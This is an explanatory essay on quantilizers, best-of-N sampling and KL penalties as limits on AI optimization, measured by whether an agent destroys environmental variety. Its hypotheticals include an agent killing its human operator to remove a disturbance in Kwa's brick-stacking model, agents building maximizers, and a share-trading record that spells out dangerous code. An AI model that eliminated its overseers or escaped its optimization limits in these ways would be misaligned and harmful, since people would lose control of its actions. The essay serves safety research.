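Another criterion is *disordering potential*, the highest Shannon entropy that the agent could give to the future path of the world. Dima and colleagues want agents to avoid states with a high disordering potential, so that an internal failure can't throw the world into disorder. But varied worlds tend to have a high disordering potential. In the running example, eight equally likely disturbances contribute three bits per round whatever the agent does, while six contribute about 2.6, so an agent that tries to keep its disordering potential low has a reason to remove two of the eight disturbances.

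Counting only the disorder that the agent itself could add would not be enough to fix this in the valley. With all ten kinds of plant in place, the agent can choose among 1,024 combinations, which is ten bits. Once it has cleared all but one kind, the count falls to two outcomes, or one bit, but only because the agent has little left to destroy.

Other criteria could protect variety indirectly. Dima and colleagues suggest keeping the agent close to a default policy, such as one learned from humans, which would protect variety as far as the default does. SatisfIA suggests considering an agent's capacity to alter the world drastically. Limiting that capacity could keep the agent from clearing a valley, but might also keep it from acquiring a third response that would have removed its reason to simplify.

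The most promising criterion on SatisfIA's list is the amount of change an agent makes to its environment. Penalizing change would discourage the agent from removing disturbances or clearing the valley, but the effect depends on how the designer measures change. If nine of the valley's ten kinds of plant together cover only 1% of its area, removing all nine is a small change by area but a large one by number of kinds.

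The designer also has to decide what to compare the result with. SatisfIA suggests, among other options, measuring the distance between the final state of the world and its initial state. Suppose the valley has ten ponds, and each is equally likely to be full or dry at the end of the season, whatever its state at the start. On average, five ponds will end up different from how they began if the agent does nothing, and none will if it controls the water to keep every pond as it was. So the penalty for change would reward the agent for reducing the ponds' variety from ten bits to zero.

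Comparing the result with what would have happened without the agent avoids this problem, provided the agent can predict that. Holding the ponds constant would then count as a change, and so would reintroducing a lost plant. The agent would therefore tend to leave the world with the variety it would have had anyway, and let any decline already under way continue.

A designer could instead make variety part of the target. The agent might have to keep all ten kinds of plant, or leave at least as many kinds of disturbance as it found. A minimum is probably safer than a reward for maximum variety, which an agent could earn by filling the world with random noise. A plan that reduces variety below the minimum is unacceptable under any selection rule.

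## How far quantilizing limits the destruction of variety

The designer of a quantilizer directly sets the fraction of plans that qualify, whereas the designer of a satisficer sets a threshold and doesn't control how many plans pass it. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015 and published a paper on them in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* describes a quantilizer with a human base distribution as behaving like a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

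### The definition

Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and let q be a number above 0 and no higher than 1. The quantilizer lines up all actions from the highest expected utility to the lowest. Starting with the best, it multiplies each action's base probability by 1/q until the total reaches 1. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then:

- Q(a) = p(a)/q for every action above the cut-off
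- Q(a) = whatever probability is left, for the action at the cut-off
- Q(a) = 0 for every action below the cut-off

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions the base distribution might produce.

Suppose a human operator controls the system in the running example, and removing disturbances carries no penalty. The operator responds poorly in 60% of cases, responds as well as possible in 30%, removes disturbance 7 in 9%, and removes both 6 and 7 in 1%. The table compares the operator (q = 1) with three quantilizers.

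| Action | Success rate | q = 1 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 6 and 7 | 100% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 100% |
| Remove 7 only | 86% | 9% | 36% | 90% | 0% |
| Respond as well as possible | 75% | 30% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Respond poorly | 50% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average success rate | | 61% | 80% | 87% | 100% |
| Average number of disturbances removed | | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1.1 | 2 |

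The operator simplifies the environment one time in ten. The quantilizer with q = 0.25 does so four times in ten, and the one with q = 0.1 does so every time.

The definition does not specify how to treat actions that tie at the cut-off. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, orders them arbitrarily, while Turner and Tadepalli divide the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. This choice can affect variety. Suppose that planting one crop and planting a mixture tie for the highest yield, and that each has a base probability of 10%. With q = 0.1, an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily might always plant the single crop, whereas one that uses the proportional rule would plant it half the time.

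### A ceiling on every action

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This is obvious for actions above the cut-off, which get exactly p(a)/q, and for actions below it, which get nothing. The action at the cut-off gets only what is left of the total, and if that were more than p(a)/q, the cut-off would lie further down the list. So for every action:

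Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives a ceiling on the expected cost:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if neither the agent nor its designer knows what the cost is. If the cost is the number of disturbances removed, the operator's average is 0.11. The quantilizers with q = 0.25 and q = 0.1 reach exactly four and ten times that, because the actions that remove disturbances also succeed most often. With q = 0.01 the factor is only about 18, because the agent can't remove more than two disturbances.

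LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a close relative of it is common in work with language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces N outputs and a scoring function picks the best. *BOND* (2024) derives the exact probability of choosing an output y:

π(y) × p≤(y)^(N−1) × Σ (p<(y)/p≤(y))^(i−1), for i = 1 to N

Here π(y) is the model's own probability of producing y, p<(y) is the chance that a random output scores lower than y, and p≤(y) is the chance that it scores no higher than y. The middle factor is at most 1, and the sum has N terms that are each at most 1, so best-of-N sampling makes any output at most N times as likely as before. Best-of-100 has the same ceiling as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but it favors the best action a little less. If that action has a base probability of 1%, the quantilizer always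 takes it, while best-of-100 takes it 63% of the time.

This kind of selection requires many samples for what it achieves. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn measured its benefit in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Choosing the top 1% provides log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits and takes about 100 samples. Jermyn doubted that this could compete with using a larger model.

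### Why no other rule does better

Taylor proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility among agents that never multiply any non-negative cost by more than 1/q.

Any rule that meets this requirement must keep the probability of each action a at or below p(a)/q. Suppose a rule took some action a\* with a probability above p(a\*)/q. Let the cost be 1/p(a\*) for that action and zero for all others. The base distribution's expected cost is then 1, but the rule's is above 1/q, which violates the requirement.

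If each action's probability has a ceiling, the agent gets the most expected utility by giving the best action as much probability as its ceiling allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. Any rule that sometimes takes a worse action while a better one is below its ceiling could be improved by shifting some probability to the better one. A rule that can't be improved this way is a quantilizer.

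Quantilizing limits harm only because the agent chooses at random. Many algorithms combine imitation with optimization by maximizing a weighted sum of the two, and Carey points out that such an algorithm may always choose the same action. If a human would take that action one time in 1,000, any harm it causes becomes 1,000 times as likely. When there is a continuum of actions, the loss has no limit.

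Taylor's proof applies to designers who want protection against every possible cost, so the case for quantilizing is strongest when the designer doesn't know what to measure. A designer who cares only about variety, and can measure it, may do better by limiting the loss of variety directly. In the running example, an agent forbidden to remove disturbances can still succeed 75% of the time. The quantilizer with q = 0.25 succeeds 80% of the time but removes 0.44 disturbances on average.

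Taylor also described "targeted-impact" quantilizing, which requires low impact only in a chosen domain. Variety might be such a domain, but Jermyn couldn't see how the method improves on ordinary quantilizing, because the two methods' final conditions appeared to be the same.

### The ceiling on drastic simplification

Suppose a human would drastically simplify the environment one time in 1,000, for example by clearing a whole valley to plant one crop. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most 10% of the time. The ceiling for other cases is:

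| Base probability of drastic simplification | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Once the base probability of a drastic simplification reaches q, the ceiling on the agent's chance of choosing one is 100%, so it sets no limit. Below q, the chance reaches the ceiling only if every drastic simplification ranks above the cut-off. If only half of them do, weighted by base probability, a ceiling of 10% corresponds to an actual chance of 5%.

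A 10% chance of permanently losing most of a valley's species is still high. Quantilizing also only limits how likely the agent is to clear the valley, without making it averse to the loss. Among the actions above the cut-off, the quantilizer chooses in the same proportions as the base distribution, however much variety each action destroys. It won't give up any utility to save a species. If the price of timber rises and clearing the valley moves from just below the cut-off to well above it, the chance of clearing goes from zero to 10%.

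The ceiling limits rare protective acts as well as rare destructive ones. If a human would restore a damaged meadow one time in 1,000, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 restores it at most one time in 10, and never if restoration ranks below the cut-off.

How far quantilizing protects variety then depends on q, and the designer has a reason to keep lowering it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe. It also warns that the designer can keep improving the agent's apparent performance by accepting more risk, until the agent fails, possibly quite suddenly. In the operator example, lowering q from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the success rate by only seven percentage points, but it raises the chance that the agent simplifies its environment from 40% to 100%.

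*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses what happens to a true goal when an agent selects a smaller and smaller top fraction of plans, ranked by an imperfect measure of that goal. Stricter selection remains useful if the true goal has a heavier tail, meaning more frequent extreme values, than the error in the measure. As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, stricter selection stops helping and eventually does harm. Suppose the measure is crop yield, and the true goal also includes the valley's wildlife. If the highest yields mostly come from plans that wipe out the wildlife, lowering q makes the outcome worse even as yields rise.

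*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect measure will cause a catastrophe unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But an agent that stays close enough to a base distribution can do better than people do now, even with a modest amount of information. This supports some middle value of q but doesn't determine which one.

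### Do quantilizers avoid narrowing the future?

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *Mild optimization*, writing that quantilizers "actively avoid narrowing down the future too much", even if a narrower future would have very high utility. This sounds like an aversion to narrowing the future, which the definition of a quantilizer doesn't include.

He reasons that a quantilizer acts as though an adversary could make some outcomes arbitrarily bad. The adversary's only constraint is that the status quo can't become too bad on average, so it can do the most damage by attacking outcomes that are very unlikely under the status quo. An agent that aims for one such outcome is an easy target, so it does better to spread its chances over many good outcomes.

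The operator example can put numbers on this. Suppose the operator's actions have a hidden cost that averages k, but nobody knows which actions are responsible. In the worst case, the quantilizer's hidden cost is k/q. Subtracting this from the average success rate gives the result that each quantilizer can guarantee:

| Hidden cost k | q = 1 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
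| 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.90 | q = 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.00 | q = 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.67 | −1.00 | q = 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −9.00 | q = 1 |

A designer who fears greater hidden harm should choose a larger q, which spreads the agent's choice over more actions but makes it somewhat less successful. In that sense Yudkowsky is right. But it is the designer who exercises this caution, by choosing q, and the agent that then draws from the top fraction has no further preference for a varied future.

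Quantilizing preserves uncertainty about which action the agent will take, which is different from variety in the world afterwards. Suppose a quantilizer is equally likely to cover a valley with any one of ten crops. Its choice has 3.3 bits of uncertainty, but the valley ends up with only one crop whichever it chooses. If an agent is instead certain to leave the valley alone, its choice has zero bits of uncertainty, and every kind of plant survives.

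Taylor's quantilizer selects among actions, whereas Yudkowsky describes one that selects among outcomes, using what would happen if it did nothing as the baseline. His version comes closer to protecting variety because it limits how likely the agent can make any particular state of the world. But it can still impoverish the world, even if most of the uncertainty about it remains. Suppose that without the agent, every combination of the valley's ten kinds of plant would be equally likely to survive, which gives 1,024 possibilities. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 narrows these to 128, so the uncertainty falls from ten bits to seven. If it gains utility from bare ground, it picks the 128 combinations with the fewest kinds, and about 2.5 kinds survive on average instead of five.

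Yudkowsky also cautions that a quantilizer would probably fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable given the status quo. The survival of all ten kinds of plant in a valley would be one such outcome, if the plants are likely to die out without help.

### Many small decisions

The ceiling applies to a single draw from the base distribution. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Taylor explained why in 2015, using two simple games.

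In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution is uniform and q is 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both of its numbers lie between 0.875 and 1. If it quantilizes the two games together, it picks a random pair from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

If harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875, it happens one time in 64 under the base distribution. Quantilizing the games together makes it happen one time in eight, which is eight times as often and equal to the ceiling. Quantilizing them separately makes it happen every time, which is 64 times as often. With n separate decisions, the factor can be as high as (1/q)^n.

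Decisions that standardize things one at a time fit this pattern well. Suppose a human would plant maize, the highest-yielding crop, in each of a farm's ten fields with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that decides field by field plants maize in all ten, which the human would do only once in ten billion times.

Whether this breaks the ceiling depends on how the harms combine. If each maize field does the same amount of harm, the expected harm rises tenfold, from one field's worth to ten. More generally, if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision, separate quantilizing never multiplies the expected total by more than 1/q. But if the harm comes from having maize everywhere, for example because a single blight can then destroy the whole harvest, the probability of that harm rises by a factor of ten billion.

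If the agent judged the whole farm as one plan, the ceiling would apply again, and the chance of maize in all ten fields would be at most one in a billion. But the agent would be much less useful, since it would plant about 2.8 fields of maize on average instead of ten.

The effects of even mild selection add up over many decisions. If each of 200 independent decisions has a 1% chance of permanently removing some disturbance, quantilizing each one with q = 0.5 can double that to 2%. The chance that nothing is removed then falls from 13% to below 2%. Quantilizing all 200 decisions together wouldn't protect against this, because actions drawn from the base distribution already remove something 87% of the time, which is more than q.

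Taylor warns against treating costs as additive in practice, using the example of an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution gives each option a 50% chance, so no rule can more than double the probability of either one. But another computer records the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI, the sequence is disastrous even though each trade looks harmless.

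Taylor didn't think quantilizing each trade separately would produce this sequence, but the example shows that the sequence would pass a safety test that only adds up the harm from each trade. Standardizing is more worrying in one respect, because it doesn't require a hidden code. If maize is the best crop in every field, the same ranking favors it in every decision, and quantilizing each field separately is enough to make the whole farm uniform.

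### Long tasks

The ceiling also becomes useless if a single plan has too many steps. Thomas Kwa's *The murderous shortcut* (2024) illustrates this with an agent that has to stack N bricks in consecutive steps. At each step, an agent following the base distribution places a normal brick with probability 1/4 or a wobbly brick with probability 1/4. With probability 10^−20, it kills the human operator and also places a normal brick. Otherwise it does nothing, which breaks the run. Kwa then considers only the sequences that complete the tower, as a quantilizer with a suitable q would.

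If both kinds of brick are safe, killing the operator has little advantage and becomes likely only when the tower needs about 10^20 bricks. In the second version, the operator is clumsy and will knock the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. This makes the operator a disturbance, in the sense used here, and killing the operator removes that disturbance.

The agent can then succeed in two ways. It can place a normal brick every time, which has a probability of (1/4)^N. Or it can kill the operator at some point, after which either kind of brick will do, so each later step is about twice as likely to go well. The odds of murder are therefore about:

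4 × 10^−20 × (2^N − 1) to 1

The chance of murder is about 4% with 60 bricks and over 99% with 75. Kwa calculates that the operator could survive a tower of 1,000 bricks only if the base probability of murder were an impossibly low 2^−1000 per step.

This doesn't contradict the ceiling, because the base distribution completes a 75-brick tower only about once in 10^42 attempts, which makes q about 10^−42, far below the base probability of murder. The result depends heavily on this low success rate. If the base distribution placed a normal brick 99% of the time, it would complete the tower in about 47% of attempts, and the chance of murder among successful attempts would be below 10^−17. Quantilizing is much safer when the base distribution already succeeds fairly often.

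In the model, removing a disturbance that matters only once gives the agent a small advantage, but removing one that restricts every later step gives it an advantage that doubles with each step. That advantage can outweigh even a tiny base probability.

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizing to sequences of decisions in 2018. In her model, the world moves between a finite number of states, and a hidden penalty depends on the current state. The total cost is an average of these penalties over time, with less weight on later steps. Let Z(s) be the weighted share of time that a policy spends in state s, and let Z₀(s) be the share for a trusted reference policy. Kosoy's agent maximizes:

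expected reward − η × (the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s) over all states)

The number η determines how cautious the agent is. As with ordinary quantilizing, the ratio is the most by which the agent can multiply a hidden harm. Kosoy proved that if the weights fall by a constant factor per step, the best policy needs no memory of the past and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. However, the method no longer amounts to drawing from a top fraction.

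This works for variety if the states contain enough information. If each state lists what grows in all ten fields, "maize everywhere" is a rare state under the reference policy, so the agent is penalized heavily for spending much time there. If a state describes only the field that the agent is working on, the model can't represent a loss that depends on the pattern across all the fields. But each additional fact can double the number of states. Recording whether each of ten kinds of plant is present takes 1,024 states, and Taylor's share-trading record would take about 2^1,000,000, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states can still be too slow to use.

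### Whether a quantilizer builds a maximizer

The argument that satisficers may build maximizers doesn't necessarily extend to quantilizers. According to MIRI's summary, maximizing is an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If the base distribution makes delegation to a maximizer very unlikely, the quantilizer will rarely delegate, even if doing so would maximize its expected utility. Yudkowsky considers this the key idea in quantilizing, and writes that a quantilizer isn't "just as happy" to rewrite itself into a maximizer.

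*Embedded Agency* is more sceptical, arguing that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its decision rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both views are defensible, because this one concerns whether the agent has a reason not to build a maximizer, while the other concerns how often it will build one. If a human would build a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000, whatever it prefers. If humans build optimizing software every day, this limit offers no protection, and the agent has no preference against building a maximizer either.

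Repetition also weakens this protection. If each of 300 independent decisions has a one in 10,000 chance of building a maximizer, the chance of building at least one is about 3%. A single maximizer may be enough to destroy variety, because it has no ceiling of its own.

One critic rejects quantilizers altogether on the ground that they are nearly equivalent to perfect optimizers with very short outputs. The argument compares a quantilizer that draws from the top 2^−n of random strategies with an optimizer that can choose any strategy it can specify in n bits:

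- A strategy that takes n bits to specify makes up roughly one in 2^n of all random strategies. A quantilizer with a slightly smaller q than 2^−n therefore does at least as well as the best of these short strategies.
- In the other direction, the optimizer can use a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies. One of the first 2^n or so is likely to be in the top 2^−n, and the optimizer needs only about n bits to give its position on the list.

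The two agents therefore do equally well, give or take a constant number of bits. The critic adds that MIRI had already considered controlling AIs by restricting their outputs and wasn't satisfied with that approach. A short output can be dangerous if it starts something larger, such as "go to a computer and type this program". If the program builds a maximizer, a short strategy has released an agent with no such limit.

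Setting q = 0.01 allows a quantilizer fewer than seven bits of selection, which isn't enough for a single character of a typical program. But if the base distribution is random, the quantilizer needs a much smaller q to do anything useful, and a smaller q allows more bits. For example, almost all random movements of a coffee-making robot are useless twitching, so q would have to be extraordinarily small for the robot to make any coffee.

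A better reply starts from a base distribution that imitates humans. Suppose people operate the robot by remote control and succeed in making coffee about half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 then does better than the average operator, although it has the equivalent of only two bits to choose among things that people might do. It doesn't need bits to specify how a person moves a cup, because the base distribution already contains that.

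The equivalence still holds after this reply, but the length of a strategy now depends on how rarely humans use it. An action that a human would take one time in 1,000 is about ten bits long. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has 6.6 bits, about 3.3 too few, which is the same tenfold gap that limits its chance of taking the action to 10%. The critic's argument is therefore another way of stating the ceiling. It becomes a serious objection if people often build maximizers or clear valleys, because those strategies would then be short.

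The bits also add up over repeated decisions. Three hundred separate draws with q = 0.01 provide nearly 2,000 bits, enough to specify a program of about 250 characters. To use them that way, the agent would have to rank each small choice by how it contributes to the whole program. An agent that plans ahead might do this, so designers have reason to be wary of quantilizing each decision separately, even when each q is fairly large.

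### When actions can also add variety

The ceiling on expected cost assumes that the cost is never negative. Carey examines what happens without this assumption. In this model, the designer's true reward is the sum of an explicit reward U, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward I, which it doesn't. Human demonstrations are adequate if their implicit reward is at least −k on average, so they may include a little hidden harm.

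If I can never be above some number c, a quantilizer guarantees at least:

E[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

Here E[U] is the quantilizer's expected explicit reward. For a suitable q, no other rule has a better guarantee against hidden rewards of this kind. When hidden effects can only be harmful, c is zero and the formula reduces to E[U] − k/q, as in the table of hidden costs.

The last term matters when actions can add variety as well as destroy it. Suppose a gardener introduces one new kind of plant in nine weeks out of ten and loses nine kinds in the tenth, so the average change is zero. Here k = 0 and c = 1. If the destructive week always has the best yield, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 repeats only that week and loses nine kinds every time. This loss equals the worst case in the formula, 1 × (1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9.

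The original ceiling still holds if the designer counts only the losses. The gardener loses 0.9 kinds a week on average and the quantilizer loses nine, ten times as many. Unlike the gardener, the quantilizer doesn't make up for its losses. People often destroy variety in one place while restoring it in another, so a net record that looks harmless may include large losses that a quantilizer can select.

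Carey considers two other cases. If losses are limited but hidden gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating, never from anything in between. An action that the quantilizer rarely takes could have a hidden gain large enough to keep the human's average respectable while every other action does harm. If neither gains nor losses are limited, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

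For an agent that acts freely over a long period, the last case may be the most realistic, since even ordinary actions can have enormous effects in either direction. For a narrow task, a designer might reasonably argue that hidden effects are mostly harmful and that the human rarely causes them. Even then, quantilizing is worthwhile only if the top fraction of the human's actions does noticeably better than the average one. If all of the actions are about equally useful, a smaller q adds risk for almost no benefit, and the designer should leave q at 1.

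## What quantilizers inherit from their base distribution

The 1/q ceiling limits how far a quantilizer departs from its base distribution, so it doesn't protect against actions that are already common in that distribution. Designers usually suggest human behaviour as the base, and people have long drained marshes, felled mixed woods and standardized crops.

A quantilizer takes only actions that have some probability under its base distribution, and it takes the high-scoring ones more often than they occur in that distribution. If actions that simplify the environment are common in the base distribution and score well, the quantilizer will therefore take them even more often.

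To make it exact, let *s* be the probability that an action drawn from the base simplifies the environment. Let *b* be the share of those simplifying actions, weighted by base probability, that reach the top fraction *q*. Then:

share of the quantilizer's actions that simplify = *s* × *b*/*q*

This is the formula for a satisficer that picks at random, with *q* in place of the share of acceptable plans. Suppose that 30% of a farmer's plans standardize something and that *q* = 0.1. If one in ten of the standardizing plans scores in the top 10% of all plans, the quantilizer standardizes 30% of the time, just as the farmer does. If one in five does, it standardizes 60% of the time, and if only one in fifty does, 6%. A quantilizer can preserve variety better than its base distribution if standardizing plans tend to score badly. The argument therefore depends on how often the base distribution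 standardizes and how well those plans score.

### How much people already homogenize

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reports in *The State of the World's Biodiversity for Food and Agriculture* (2019) that people grow about 6,000 plant species for food, but nine of them made up 66% of crop production in 2014. The FAO classes 26% of 7,745 local livestock breeds as at risk of extinction and lacks data on most of the others.

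Wild species show a similar pattern, which ecologists call biotic homogenization. Frank Rahel's *Homogenization of Fish Faunas Across the United States* (2000) compares the fish of 48 states before European settlement with those of today. Pairs of states now have an average of 15.4 more species in common, mainly because people stocked the same food and sport fish nearly everywhere. A state can gain species this way while the country becomes more uniform.

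James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) traces much deliberate simplification to the needs of government. Officials can tax and manage only what they can count, so they make land and people more "legible", or easier to survey from a distance. One of Scott's examples is scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where foresters seeking a steady timber income replaced mixed woods with straight rows of same-age Norway spruce.

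These figures describe the state of the world, not how often someone acts to simplify it, so none of them is a value of *s*. A farmer who sows wheat where wheat grew last year removes no diversity, but the harvest still counts towards the nine dominant crops. Even a small *s* can matter a great deal if the losses are permanent, because they add up over many decisions.

### Whether the best-scoring plans standardize

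Scott's forests are evidence on both sides. The first generation of pure spruce grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Later generations did worse, and Scott quotes a forester's estimate that production fell by 20 to 30%. The decline took about a century to become clear.

In one case, mixing rice varieties was better from the start. *Genetic Diversity and Disease Control in Rice* (2000), by Youyong Zhu and colleagues, describes farmers in Yunnan, China, who planted varieties vulnerable to blast, a fungal disease, among resistant ones. The vulnerable varieties yielded 89% more and had 94% less severe blast than when grown alone.

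The ranking often depends on the utility function's time horizon. Suppose pure spruce yields 100 units of timber in its first generation and 75 in its second, while a mixed wood yields 90 in each. The spruce ranks higher over one generation, by 100 to 90, but the mixed wood ranks higher over two, by 180 to 175. The ranking also depends on which goods the function includes. The German foresters' tables included timber but not the fodder, firewood and medicinal plants that villagers took from the same woods.

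So *b* is probably high when the utility function measures one product over a short period. Such functions are also the easiest to write, so the inheritance argument is stronger in practice than the mixed historical evidence suggests. If the utility function instead counts several products over a long period, the quantilizer may select the rice farmers' methods.

### Uniform and do-nothing bases

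A designer who distrusts human habits could give every plan the same base probability. In the running example, there are 320 plans, and 64 of them remove disturbances 6 and 7 without penalty. If the quantilizer divides ties in proportion to base probability, the results are:

| q | How often the agent removes 6 and 7 | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 71% |
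| 0.02 | 100% | 86% |

A uniform base starts out much worse than the human operator in the earlier example, who removed both disturbances 1% of the time, because it does not favor leaving things alone. In the valley with ten kinds of plant, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a uniform base over all 1,024 combinations would keep all ten kinds less than 10% of the time, even if that outcome scored highest.

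Turner and Tadepalli's quantilizer result assumes a uniform base distribution because the proof relies on treating all outcomes alike. With a human base distribution, the number of outcomes in a set matters less than how likely people are to bring them about. If people almost always leave a valley as it is, that single outcome can be more probable than the other 1,023 combined. A human base distribution can therefore protect variety in a way that counting outcomes would not reveal, provided that people do tend to leave things alone.

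The opposite choice is a base distribution that always does nothing, which makes the quantilizer do nothing too, whatever q is. This quantilizer removes no disturbances, but it is useless and does not stop any decline already under way.

Adding inaction to a human base distribution has limited benefit because it only changes what a given value of q means. Suppose the base does nothing 99% of the time and acts as a human would the remaining 1%. If q = 0.001 and the best human actions all score higher than doing nothing, the agent draws from the top tenth of human actions, exactly as a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and an ordinary human base would.

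### Learned imitations of people

Nobody can write down the probability of everything a person might do, so a practical quantilizer needs a model that has learned to imitate people. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests training a language model on human text, then prompting it with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish some task and is about to explain how. The model's possible continuations form the base distribution.

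The designer then chooses the base partly by choosing the prompt. Jermyn points out that the model might imitate someone who wrongly believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person makes the output more useful but also makes bad outcomes more likely, because capable people can do more damage. The prompt would probably also affect variety, with the same model producing more standardizing plans when the prompt describes an efficient land manager than when it describes a botanist.

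Lowering q adds a further risk because the quantilizer then draws on rarer outputs, and Jermyn worries that some of these may imitate a deceptive AI instead of a person. A commenter on the post thought quantilizers should instead be judged against systems that don't start from a generative model. In the commenter's view, quantilizers are meant to be safer than those systems, and can be if the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter expected the main dangers to come from unsafe training distributions, which is the general form of the inheritance argument.

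Very accurate imitation causes a different problem, because it can leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Given enough information about one farmer and one field, a model may assign nearly all the probability to planting barley. The designer can widen the base distribution by varying small details, such as the order in which the farmer considers the options, or by imitating a whole population. Either way, part of the distribution's variety comes from the designer's decisions about what information to give the model.

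### Best-of-N sampling and KL penalties

Developers of language models already use two methods that resemble quantilizing. One is best-of-N sampling, which has a ceiling of N on how much more likely any output can become. The other is training with a KL penalty, a charge for departing from the base model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. If π(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a and p(a) is the base probability, it is:

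KL = Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/p(a))

The KL divergence of an agent's policy π from the base distribution p is the average, over the agent's own actions, of the logarithm of π(a)/p(a), the ratio of an action's probability under π to its probability under p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A quantilizer limits the largest value of this ratio, while a KL penalty increases with the average logarithm. The post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* places both measures in a single family of distances between distributions.

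If r(a) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best policy is:

π(a) ∝ p(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

Each action's probability rises smoothly with its reward, without the quantilizer's cut-off. In the earlier example, the operator simplifies the environment 10% of the time. With the success rate as the reward and β = 0.1, the penalized agent does so 52% of the time. Like a quantilizer, it inherits the operator's simplifying actions and takes them more often.

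*BOND* proves that best-of-N sampling is the exact solution of a KL-penalized problem in which the reward depends only on an output's rank and the penalty weight β is 1/(N − 1). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a version that chooses randomly among n samples, favouring those with higher rewards. As n grows, its results approach those of the best KL-penalized policy for an ordinary reward.

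They differ in how well they contain rare actions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that best-of-n has at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Suppose that a human would clear a valley one time in 1,000 and that clearing it scores higher than anything else:

| Method | KL divergence from the base | Highest chance of clearing the valley |
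|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | at most 4.6 nats | 10% |
| Best-of-100 | at most 3.6 nats | 9.5% |
| Any policy within a KL limit of 4.6 nats | at most 4.6 nats | 75% |

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the probability of one action changes greatly. An agent can raise an action's probability from 10^−20 to 1% with a divergence of about 0.4 nats from the base distribution, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise it only to 10^−18.

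This weakness matters most if the reward sometimes contains enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while doing no more real good than the base policy. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can bring large real gains. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future rewards may not have them.

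Repeated selection can also change the base. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) finds that when a model is trained for best-of-N use, the updates come almost entirely from its highest-ranked outputs. *BOND* trains a model to imitate the results of best-of-N sampling, then repeats the process from the new model. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024. Over those ten rounds, an action that started with a probability of one in a million and always scored highest would rise to about one in 1,000. A designer who took the trained model as a trusted base and set q = 0.01 could raise this to 10% without exceeding the ceiling.

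### When the base is only an imitation

A ceiling or penalty limits how far an agent departs from the base distribution it actually uses. If that base is an imperfect imitation of a person, the agent may still do things the person would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL penalty can fail for this reason.

Suppose a human would never clear the valley, but the imitation gives clearing a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitation and an infinite divergence from the human. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can clear the valley 10% of the time.

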